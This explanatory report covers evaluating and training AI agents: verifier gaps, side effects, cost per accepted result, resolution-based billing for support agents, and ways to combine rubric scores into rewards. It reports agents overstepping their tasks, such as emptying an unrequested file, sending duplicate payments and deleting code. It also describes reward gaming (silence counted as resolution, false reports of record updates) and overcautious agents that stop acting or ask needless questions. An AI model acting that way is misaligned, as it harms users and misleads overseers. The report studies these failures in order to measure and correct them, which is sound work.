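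The repairs were small. Abrich gave each affected AppWorld template a check on the number of new records. WorkArena already monitors for extra changes but usually loses the evidence before grading, so the repaired version stores it somewhere safer. In these tests, the repaired verifiers rejected every faulty run and accepted every correct one. But the AppWorld repair is narrow. In one earlier run, the agent had also started playing music without being asked, and both the original and the repaired checks passed it.

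Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so these figures are not error rates for the two benchmarks. Abrich also runs a company that develops tools for checking automated actions. But the duplicates are realistic. Of AppWorld's published test runs, 249 created a payment request, and in 29 of those the agent repeated an identical request, although all 29 failed the benchmark. Three published training methods compute their reward from AppWorld's tests, so they would give a run with an undetected duplicate the same reward as a correct run, and training would neither encourage nor correct the duplicate.

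### Harmful actions in simulated workplaces

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often agents take harmful actions in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. Agents with full instructions for using the services took a harmful action in 7% to 33% of runs on 24 safety tasks, depending on the model and harness. Without those instructions, the rate on the main harness was at most 4%, but only because the agents could do very little, completing no more than 8% of ordinary tasks.

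Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on coding tasks. In one task, the user wants to append one file to another with a script that is safe to run twice. An agent did this by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95% of the 150 tasks, but they completed only 37% without causing the specific harm each task tests for.

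Neither result shows how often agents cause unwanted side effects in everyday work. ClawsBench's safety tasks are designed to induce violations, and some include malicious instructions hidden in documents. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which a weaker model had already done the damage, though their result does show that stronger models still make these mistakes.

### One deleted record or ten needless notifications

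Agent-Diff gives a run zero for any side effect, so a stray label is penalized as heavily as a deleted folder. Counting side effects is no better, because it would penalize ten needless notifications ten times as heavily as one deleted customer record.

One alternative is to grade the run by its worst action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) does this for agents under attack, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a series of increasingly harmful actions). A reversible change that affects only the user is level 2, an irreversible one is level 3, anything that reaches other people or shared data is level 4, and granting someone access is level 5. The scale is useful for sorting incidents, but it can't show whether the deleted record or the notifications are worse. Both would be level 4, because the customer database is shared and the notifications reach other people. The scale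 would also rank permanently deleting the manager's own notes below a single needless notification.

Whether anyone can undo the change matters more. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

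A deleted record may meet all three conditions if the company has a recent backup. An email that a customer has read can never meet the third. Restoring a backup can also do new damage, for example by erasing a colleague's later edits to the same file. A reversible action can still be serious. For example, a customer who is wrongly charged may miss a payment before the company refunds the money.

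Judging whether an action can be reversed is harder than these conditions suggest. Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, rated the reversibility of 536 tools on a five-level scale. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI suggestions, only 75 matched the originals, and 67 of the 73 that differed were more cautious. A company should therefore test whether it can restore its own records before relying on a rating.

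A practical way to compare side effects is to estimate how much work each would take to repair. Suppose ten notifications each waste one minute of a colleague's time. If an administrator can restore the deleted record in 20 minutes, the two side effects are similarly serious. If there is no backup and rebuilding the record takes two days, the deletion is far worse. If the notifications instead gave ten customers a wrong renewal date, they could easily be worse than a deletion that someone reversed the same day.

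Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 547 safety failures reported by users of coding tools in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. They rated 326 of the failures high or critical, reserving "critical" for immediate, irreversible harm, and 134 involved destructive operations such as deleting working code. People are more likely to report serious failures than trivial ones, so the share of all failures that are serious is probably lower.

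For the customer brief, permanent data loss and disclosure to outsiders are good candidates for hard gates. For smaller side effects, the grader could deduct points in proportion to the effort needed to repair them.

### When a penalty teaches an agent to do nothing

Researchers worked on penalties for side effects before language-model agents existed. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites Krakovna and colleagues, who penalised an agent for making situations unreachable. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach a situation in which the vase is unbroken. Turner and colleagues later penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. These methods measure impact in general, so nobody has to list the permitted changes. Abrich suggests that a before-and-after comparison could supply a similar penalty for today's agents.

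The size of the penalty matters. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its briefs and causes a side effect in 10% of its runs. If a completed brief earns 1 point and a side effect costs c points, the average reward is

0.9 − 0.1 × c

The agent averages 0.7 with a penalty of 2 but −0.1 with a penalty of 10, which is worse than the 0 it would get for doing nothing. Working carefully would score higher than doing nothing but is much harder to learn, so the agent may learn to avoid acting instead. In practice, Yu's travel agent stopped creating calendar events after it was trained on compliance verdicts.

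Caution can also make an agent look better than it is. In SABench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest side effects, but it asked a question instead of doing the work on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, more than any other model. *AgentBoundary* (2026) therefore reports task success, forbidden side effects and unnecessary refusals separately.

Asking for confirmation has a similar trade-off. In SABench, three models caused 52% to 71% fewer side effects when told to check with the user before contacting outsiders or changing anything the request hadn't named. The share of goals they met also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. That loss would probably be smaller in practice, because nobody in the test answers the agent's question, whereas a manager could say yes. Telling the models to list their planned changes first lowered the share of goals met by at most 7 points, but clearly reduced side effects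 for only one of the three.

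## Measuring cost and business outcomes

A careful agent checks its work and asks questions, which makes each run more expensive and takes up the manager's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the work the company can use.

### Cost per accepted result

A company can divide everything it spends on an agent's work by the number of results it accepts:

cost per accepted result = (model use + tools + human review + correction) ÷ accepted results

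Suppose two agents each write 100 customer briefs. The model and tools cost $0.50 per run for Agent A and $2 for Agent B. An employee whose time costs $60 an hour spends six minutes reviewing each brief and another 30 minutes correcting each one that fails. Agent A's briefs pass review 60% of the time, and Agent B's pass 90% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Model use and tools | $50 | $200 |
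| Review of 100 briefs | $600 | $600 |
| Correction of failed briefs | $1,200 | $300 |
| Total | $1,850 | $1,100 |
| Cost per accepted brief | $18.50 | $11.00 |

Agent A costs a quarter as much per run but about two-thirds more per accepted brief. Human time makes up most of the cost per accepted brief for both agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners working on 86 deployed agents. The interviewed teams also described the cost of running a model as negligible next to the cost of expert labour, and most chose the most capable models they could get.

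Cost per accepted brief is easy to distort. If the company stops reviewing and accepts everything, Agent A's cost drops to $0.50 per brief, even though some of those briefs contain the 92%. A fair comparison of two agents' costs therefore requires the same review of their work, and the total should include the damage from errors in accepted briefs.

### Penalising cost in training

A developer can include cost in the reward by subtracting it:

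reward = verifier score − λ × cost in dollars

If a thorough way of working costs $2 and passes 90% of the time, and a quick one costs $0.50 and passes 60% of the time, their average rewards are 0.9 − 2λ and 0.6 − 0.5λ. These are equal when λ is 0.2, and above that, training favours the quick way. Developers can set λ using the cost of fixing a failed brief. If that cost is $30, a dollar of computing is worth a thirtieth of a pass, so λ should be about 0.03. Setting it to 0.3 would train the agent to work the quick way and skip the licence table.

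GRPO creates a further problem because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. Suppose four runs all pass, three costing $2.00 each and one costing $1.90. With λ at 0.03, their rewards differ by only 0.003, but the cheaper run gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if one run had passed and three had failed. If all four runs fail, the cheapest failure is reinforced. Leaving out the division stops small cost differences from producing large advantages, and applying the cost penalty only to runs that pass stops failed runs from being rewarded for costing less.

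The reward in Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL experiment included a penalty for extra tool calls, and the trained model made far fewer calls while becoming more accurate. But the untrained model had been making many unnecessary calls. An agent that already works efficiently has fewer of these to eliminate, so the same penalty may lead it to skip checks.

### Would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers, such as 3D models, advertising videos and floor plans. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200, although a few large projects raise the average price to about $633. Trained evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's work. The team first tried detailed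 rubrics but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the rise may come from changes to the harness and the budget. The original limit was $30 per task, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard run by the test's co-developer, Scale Labs. The newer agents had $50 or $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

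The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement can be this high by chance when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them.

The Center also built a model judge and tuned it on older agents, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The judge was far too generous to newer agents, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when they accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. A company that used this judge to calculate either agent's cost per accepted result would get less than half the true figure.

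Acceptance rates this low make each accepted project expensive even when a single attempt is cheap. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. If every attempt had used its full budget, an accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8, before review. The Center chose limits that few attempts would reach, so the actual costs are lower. A client who tries the agent first saves money only if the attempt and the review together cost less than the acceptance rate multiplied by the professional's price. For Fable 5 and an average project, they must cost less than about $100.

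Mazeika and colleagues also measure the saving from using the cheapest successful method for each project, whether agent or professional. They treat a failed agent attempt as infinitely expensive, so the professional's price applies instead. Suppose a professional charges $200 for each of three projects, and the agent completes one of them for $50. The total is then $450 instead of $600, a saving of 25%. But this assumes the client knew in advance which project the agent could do. A client who paid $50 for an attempt at each project would spend $550 in total. Reviewing each attempt for $20 would raise that to $610, more than hiring professionals for all three.

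The test leaves out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that involves talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us*, point out that the test's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

### Why business outcomes make a poor reward

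The company is ultimately paying for business outcomes, not client acceptance. The sales manager wants the customer to renew, and a brief that looks excellent may not affect that decision. Outcomes such as renewal are the closest measure of value, but they have several faults as a training signal.

Business outcomes arrive late and are noisy. Suppose an agent writes a brief for a customer meeting, and the contract comes up for renewal nine months later. The company may have replaced the model by then. If 80% of customers renew anyway, most bad briefs precede a renewal and would earn full reward. Renewals also depend on the price, the product, the manager's skill and the customer's budget.

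Business outcomes pose an added difficulty for GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The agent can write four briefs about one customer, but the manager takes only one into the meeting, so the other three have no outcome to compare.

Companies mostly track outcomes that are easier to measure. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of practitioners with deployed agents cited higher productivity as a reason for building them and 72% cited fewer hours of human work, but only 12% cited lower risk. The interviewed teams commonly compared the time a task took with and without the agent. Benefits such as lower risk take much longer to confirm, and practitioners named delayed feedback as an obstacle to evaluation. The survey dates from 2025 and its sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, so the percentages are only a rough guide to companies in general.

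### Simulated businesses

A simulation removes the delay because months of trading can pass in hours. It also lets a researcher start again from the same point. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock from suppliers and telling a second agent when to refill the machine. The shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and its instructions to restock the machine failed. It then searched for a support team that did not exist, emailed a "final notice" of closure and stopped operating the machine. A grader who read each email separately might have found them well written and missed the failure.

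That model is now old, but newer agents still have trouble with this kind of work. *AutoVend* (October 2026) gives the agent a network of machines with a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five AI agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules. The comparison is valuable because even a poor manager can make money in an easy market, so profit alone doesn't show whether the agent added anything.

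A simulated profit is only as realistic as the simulated customers. Nobody knows how to simulate whether a particular customer will renew after a meeting, so a company has to test its briefs on real customers to measure their effect.

### Randomised comparisons

If managers choose when to use the agent, they may save it for easy customers, and the renewal rate for those customers will flatter it. A randomised comparison avoids this:

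1. List the customers with a renewal coming up.
2. Assign each one at random to an agent-written brief or to the usual preparation.
3. Leave everything else as it was.
4. Compare the renewal rates of the two groups, including customers whose manager ignored the brief.

Because chance alone decides which customers get the agent, differences in price, product and budget tend to even out between the groups. A rough formula gives the number of customers required:

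customers per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the usual renewal rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. If 80% of customers renew and the company wants to detect a rise to 85%, it needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,000 customers in each group. A single brief is more likely to shift renewals by one percentage point than by five. Detecting a one-point shift takes about 25,600 customers per group, and few software companies have that many large customers.

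Support work is easier to test. With 2,000 conversations a month and a usual success rate of 60%, a company can detect a change of five percentage points in about six weeks.

A manager who reads good briefs about some customers may start preparing differently for the others, which shrinks the measured difference. Assigning managers rather than individual customers to groups prevents this, but it requires more customers because those who share a manager tend to have similar results.

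Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams had no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which split users between two versions. Companies usually keep their deployment data private, so outsiders rarely see the results.

Such an experiment takes months and gives one number for the whole agent. That is enough to choose between two agents, or to find out whether briefs that score well on a rubric also lead to more renewals. But GRPO can't use that number to rank four runs, because it doesn't score each run separately.

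### Early measures that stand in for late ones

The usual way around the delay is to measure something that happens sooner. The company could ask the manager the next day whether the brief helped, or count how many customers book a training session within two weeks.

A correlation in past data isn't enough to justify using one measure as a substitute for another, such as training bookings for renewals. Customers who book training may renew more often because they already like the product. An agent that learns to recommend training to everybody would then raise bookings without changing renewals. Better evidence is a past experiment in which a change to the agent moved both measures in the same direction, though the result may not hold for the next change.

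In customer support, a common early measure is whether the customer stops asking for help. Suppose a company replaces its support agent with a version that gives longer troubleshooting instructions and offers a human less readily. Out of 100 conversations, the results might be:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved | 60 | 55 |
| Customer asks for a person | 30 | 15 |
| Customer gives up | 10 | 30 |
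| Rate if silence counts as resolved | 70% | 85% |

The measured rate rises by 15 points while the agent solves fewer problems. Training on this measure would reward the agent for wearing customers down.

### Paying per resolved case

Some sellers of support agents charge by the result, so the definition of a result also determines the bill. CX Foundation (2026) lists four definitions and prices:

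| Product | What counts as a resolution | Listed price |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Help Agent | The customer confirms that the case is resolved | $2.00 |
| Zendesk AI agents | The customer doesn't make contact again within 72 hours | $1.50 |
| Crescendo | The ticket is closed and the customer's satisfaction rose during the conversation | $1.50 (typical) |
| Fin | The customer confirms, or leaves without going to a person within 24 hours | $0.99 |

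Fin has the lowest price but one of the loosest definitions of a billable outcome. If half of its charges were for customers whose problems remained unsolved, each solved problem would cost $1.98, about the same as Salesforce's price.

On its pricing page for Fin, Intercom counts a resolution as "confirmed" when the customer writes something like "that helped", or "assumed" when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more. Intercom charges when a frustrated customer simply leaves, but not if Fin's last message was a question or if Fin notices the frustration and passes the case to a person. It also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, describes a stricter rule in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, saying that Intercom charges only when the customer confirms, but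 Intercom's own pages don't support that.

In March 2026, Intercom widened the definition to include planned handoffs, in which Fin does the preparation and a person then approves a refund or settles a dispute. Intercom argues in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that some companies want to work this way and that Fin's preparation has value too. It now charges for these handoffs. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, also lists a $9.99 charge for a sales enquiry that meets the criteria of the company using Fin, even if Fin only sends the person enquiring to a self-service page. Neither charge depends on whether the refund goes through or the person buys anything.

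Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives examples of outcomes, such as a resolved support conversation, a customer persuaded not to cancel, or an additional sale, but no single definition. Sierra agrees on the criteria with each client in advance and in most cases charges nothing for an unresolved conversation. Negotiated criteria can fit the client's business better, but they prevent outsiders from comparing Sierra's results with anyone else's.

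### When silence counts as success

A rival seller's recount shows how much a resolution rate can depend on whether silent customers count as resolved. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović analysed 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn's support agent between October 2025 and August 2026. The agent closed 45.9% of them without human help and passed 5.7% to a person. In the other 48.4%, the customer left or stopped replying. Counting all of those conversations as resolved would raise the rate to 94.3%.

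The 94.3% is a ceiling, as Jovanović acknowledges, because some silent customers certainly didn't get what they needed. The 45.9% is also flawed, because it counts conversations the agent closed without requiring the customer to confirm anything, and Outlearn doesn't publish the confirmed share. If every closed case and half of the silent ones were real successes, the true rate would be about 70%. The recount shows that the definition of a resolution can move the figure by 48 points, but it doesn't show which sellers solve the most problems. Only three of the ten competitors that advertised a rate defined a resolution.

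One Fin customer's count suggests that the errors can be large at a single company. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of support tickets. Fin had taken part in 40, and Intercom had marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved. By bosbeest's judgement, Fin had solved only 7 of those 16, or 17.5% of the 40. The sample is small and comes from someone with a complaint, at a company whose customers often have unusual hardware problems.

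The same user describes a worse effect in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*. When a server failed, staff wrote to affected customers at once without waiting for Fin to suggest useless fixes. Each reply cost about a dollar because the customers had not yet asked for a person. It would have been cheaper to let stressed customers work through the wrong answer first. Intercom announced in May 2025 that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, then said the announcement had been a mistake. Under Sher's current rules, the charge still applies if Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help.

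### The sellers' reply

Sellers argue that charging by result gives them a reason to improve the agent. Sierra contrasts this with older software companies, which charge for each support employee's account and lose money when AI makes those employees unnecessary. Intercom makes a similar case, and lets buyers open every conversation it charged for. There is also a fair argument for counting a customer's silence as success, since a rule that required confirmation would miss the many satisfied customers who leave without replying. A buyer who could cancel a charge by adding a short reply could also get Fin's work for free.

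*Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for buyers from Intercom's Fin, warns of a conflict of interest when a seller's own AI grades its conversations and the grade determines the bill. It advises buyers to ask how many customers come back within 24 or 48 hours of a "resolved" conversation. The guide gives Fin's average resolution rate as 76% but doesn't include this return rate.

Some buyers are satisfied with the count. In a forum thread started by evidueMaker (2026), *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, one user with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited Fin several times. The user typically found only a handful of conversations counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling, and mostly blamed customers for ignoring good advice. That error rate is far lower than bosbeest's, so buyers can't assume either rate applies to them.

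The incentive argument holds only for failures that cancel the charge. Intercom reverses a charge when the customer returns to the same conversation, but not when the customer sends a separate email or calls. Participants in the thread suggest that buyers match resolved conversations to later contacts from the same customer on any channel, within 72 hours and again within seven days, then read a sample to see whether the problem was the same. They also suggest checking the payment system for any refund Fin promised.

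The match misses customers who gave up and never made contact again, so the company also has to ask a random sample of silent customers whether their problem was solved. According to Fin's guide, about 2–8% of customers answer ordinary satisfaction surveys, so the company may have to phone the people in the sample.

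## Combining the scores into a reward and training on it

Training needs a single number for each run, but the customer brief has separate scores for its figures, claims, record changes, cost and style. The formula that combines them determines which failures an agent can offset with high scores on other parts.

### The weighted average

Suppose a grader scores two runs on seven criteria, each from 0 to 1. Run A reads well but reports licence usage as 92%, when the correct figure is 78%. Run B reports the correct figure, but half of its claims lack support and its tone and format are poor.

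| Criterion | Weight | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Required sections | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support for claims | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Record field | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Format | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The usual formula is

reward = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Run A scores 7.6 ÷ 10, or 0.76, and run B scores 6.5 ÷ 10, or 0.65. If GRPO compares only these two runs, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, so training makes A's brief, which has the wrong figure, more likely.

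A weighted average assumes that success on one criterion can always compensate for failure on another. Here, good tone and format together count as much as the correct headline figure. If the company raised the figure's weight above 3.1, B would win, but a brief that was perfect apart from the figure would still beat B until the weight exceeded 3.5.

The stated weights can also be misleading. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's influence depends on how sharply the judge separates work that meets it from work that doesn't:

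influence = weight × (judge's average score when the criterion is met − average score when it isn't)

Suppose a judge without access to the licence table gives correct figures 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4. The figure has a weight of 2, so its influence is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4. If the same judge gives good tone 0.95 and bad tone 0.05, tone has an influence of 1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.9, which is more than twice the figure's influence even though tone has half the weight.

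Rescaling the scores to even out these gaps can make the rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues rescaled one judge's scores using the correct labels, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Stretching a vague score also magnifies its errors. Capping how far any one criterion could separate two runs worked better. For the licence figure, the simplest solution is to check it with a program, which gives a gap of 1 if it makes no errors.

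### Hard gates

A hard gate on the headline figure changes the formula to

reward = weighted average × gate

The gate is 1 if the figure is right and 0 if it is wrong. Run A now scores 0 and run B still scores 0.65, so training favours B. It also reinforces B's unsupported claims, at least until the agent produces a correct brief with better support.

*CARE* (2026) uses the same formula with several gates, multiplying the ordinary reward by the 0-or-1 score of each criterion the work must not fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is slightly more lenient, giving a response zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

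A hard gate makes sense only if nothing can compensate for the failure and the verifier is right about it. If a rubric has five gates and each wrongly fails 5% of good runs, independently of the others, about 23% of good runs get no reward. A gate is therefore better for a licence figure that a program can compute than for a matter of degree that a model judge often misgrades.

### Why gates alone give too little feedback

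Suppose a hard task has five gates and the agent passes each one half the time. If the gates are independent, one run in 32 passes them all. In 78% of groups of eight runs, every run fails at least one gate, so every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. A weighted average would still give a run that passed four gates a higher reward than one that passed none.

One way to keep the gate's order without losing this feedback is to reserve the upper half of the scale for briefs with the right figure:

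- **Figure right:** reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × weighted average
- **Figure wrong:** reward = 0.5 × weighted average

Run B scores 0.825 and run A scores 0.38. With these weights, every correct brief scores higher than every wrong one, and the wrong ones still get different scores from each other.

This is a problem when every run in a group has the wrong figure, because GRPO then reinforces the most polished one. Partial credit for a wrong brief should therefore come from steps towards the right figure, such as opening the licence table, and not from tone or format.

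A judge can also give credit on one criterion when the work has failed another that it depends on. If the brief recommends selling more licences because usage is 92%, a judge may give the recommendation full marks for following from the evidence in the brief, even if that figure is wrong. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this by mapping which criteria depend on others and accounting for those links in the reward. For a short rubric, a company could do the same by hand, giving credit for the recommendation only if the usage figure is right.

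### Penalties and vetoes

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each violation. In Mehta and colleagues' work on ComplexConstraints, the general formula is

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

The weights α and β are zero or more. An agent earns no credit for avoiding violations, no matter how many it avoids.

A penalty lowers the score for a violation, but the agent can still make up the loss by scoring well elsewhere. If a wrong headline figure takes another 0.2 off run A's score, A drops to 0.56 and B wins. With a penalty of 0.1, A still wins by 0.01. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, warns that runs with a high task reward can still be favoured under a fixed penalty even when they exceed the safety limit.

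Penalties can also apply to only part of the score. When an agent breaks a non-negotiable rule, *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives a penalty score to the affected dimension, such as tool use, and lets the other dimensions keep their credit.

A veto against a baseline cancels a run's gain but adds no further punishment. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses one to stop image models from exploiting known weaknesses in a preference score. If a check detects an exploit, a positive reward becomes zero and a negative one stays as it is. Applied to the brief, the formula would be

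reward = score − baseline, reduced to 0 if it is positive and the figure is wrong

If the agent's usual brief scores 0.60, run A gets 0 instead of +0.16 and run B gets +0.05, so B comes out ahead. If the usual brief scores 0.70, A gets 0 and B gets −0.05, so the wrong brief comes out ahead again. The veto treats a violation as no worse than ordinary work, which is reasonable for an exploit that raises the score slightly but too lenient for a wrong headline figure.

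### Maximising one score within limits on the others

A company may find it easier to state a limit than a price. For instance, it could ask for the best briefs possible with a wrong headline figure in at most 2% of them:

maximise the average score, subject to: share of runs with a wrong figure ≤ 2%

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis and de Schaetzen, 2026) adapts GRPO to such problems with Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier is a penalty that rises during training while the agent exceeds the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the agent is within it. Training switches from favoring run A to favoring run B once the multiplier exceeds 0.11.

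The limit applies to the average, so it allows a wrong figure in one brief out of fifty, whichever customer the brief is about. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a model may break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting. Work that must never go out with a wrong figure still needs a runtime check.

An agent trained with a limit may still be unable to meet it. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trained a small model to act as a general practitioner. The model missed 83.6% of the referrals it should have made after ordinary GRPO, and 82.1% after the constrained version.

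Girgis and de Schaetzen also found that if the scores are added before GRPO divides by their spread, raising the multiplier for one limit changes the influence of the task score and every other limit, because it changes the spread. They avoid this by normalising each score separately before adding them.

*GDPO* (2026) also normalises ordinary rewards separately before adding them, because adding them first loses information. In a group of two, adding first gives a run that wins on one criterion the same advantage, +1, as a run that wins on five. Separate normalisation preserves that difference, but run B still loses. It gains 2 points for the figure and loses 5 for support, efficiency, tone and format, so its total is −3 and run A's is +3.

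### Experiments that change only the formula

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) kept the criteria the same and changed only the formula. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer health questions, then measured how well it met detailed criteria like those used in training (coverage) and whether, by separate criteria that doctors had written, it made the right decision for the user (appropriateness).

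| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under the weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgency, and it is much easier to write. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Changing the weights didn't help, but requiring related criteria to be met together recovered about a third of the loss.

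Rewriting each group of criteria as a single description with its own failure condition raised appropriateness to 36.8. Merging all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group did equally well on appropriateness but had lower coverage, and in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward. Partial credit within the rewritten groups worked about as well as strict gates, so the result supports judging related criteria together more than it supports using gates.

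Every version in the table still made less appropriate decisions than the untrained model. An AI judge scored both measures. The size of the problem depends on the subject, and in a parallel experiment on writing tasks, training with the weighted sum improved appropriateness.

An all-or-nothing reward can work well when the model already succeeds fairly often. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Before training, the model met every criterion on 51.4% of prompts. This rose to 58.1% with an all-or-nothing reward, but only to 53.6% when the reward was the share of criteria met. The test was also all-or-nothing, which favours the first reward. The share-based reward did better on one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%).

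### Rubrics as Rewards

The best-known evidence for training on rubrics is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR. Compared with judges that gave one overall score without a rubric, its best method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

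Gunjal and colleagues had AI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question. One version of the reward was a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. In the other, which did better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Because the judge decides how much each criterion counts in this second version, a company using it can't say exactly how much a wrong licence figure lowers the score.

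The headline comparison mixes two advantages, because the rubric also passes on information from the reference answer. A smaller experiment on HealthBench helps to separate them:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
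| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The gain from 23.9% to 32.0% is the most relevant here because it suggests that rubrics help even without a reference answer. In another comparison, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional didn't hurt (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them). Training on only the essential criteria did worse, at 34.9%.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may be specific to that grader. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has fixed answers, but the gain there was much smaller. The study trained only one base model and didn't cover agents that use tools.

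### CoreCraft and ComplexConstraints

CoreCraft, Surge AI's simulation of customer support at an online seller of computer parts, is closer to enterprise work. It has over 2,500 records and 23 tools. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 tasks with expert-written rubrics. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and the reward for each attempt was the unweighted share of criteria that its final response met, with no gates.

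After one pass through the tasks, the share of 150 held-out tasks on which the agent met *every* criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Partial credit can therefore improve complete success too. The agent also improved on three benchmarks from outside CoreCraft:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
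| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

On Toolathlon, the share of tasks the agent completed on all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. This is good evidence that the agent learned more than the details of one simulated shop.

The results don't show which part of the training helped. Mehta and colleagues credit the expert rubrics and realistic tasks, but they didn't train a comparison model with simpler rubrics, synthetic tasks or a different reward, and leave such tests to future work. The held-out tasks come from the same simulated company as the training tasks. Because the judge graded only the final response, the agent could be rewarded for falsely reporting that it had updated a record.

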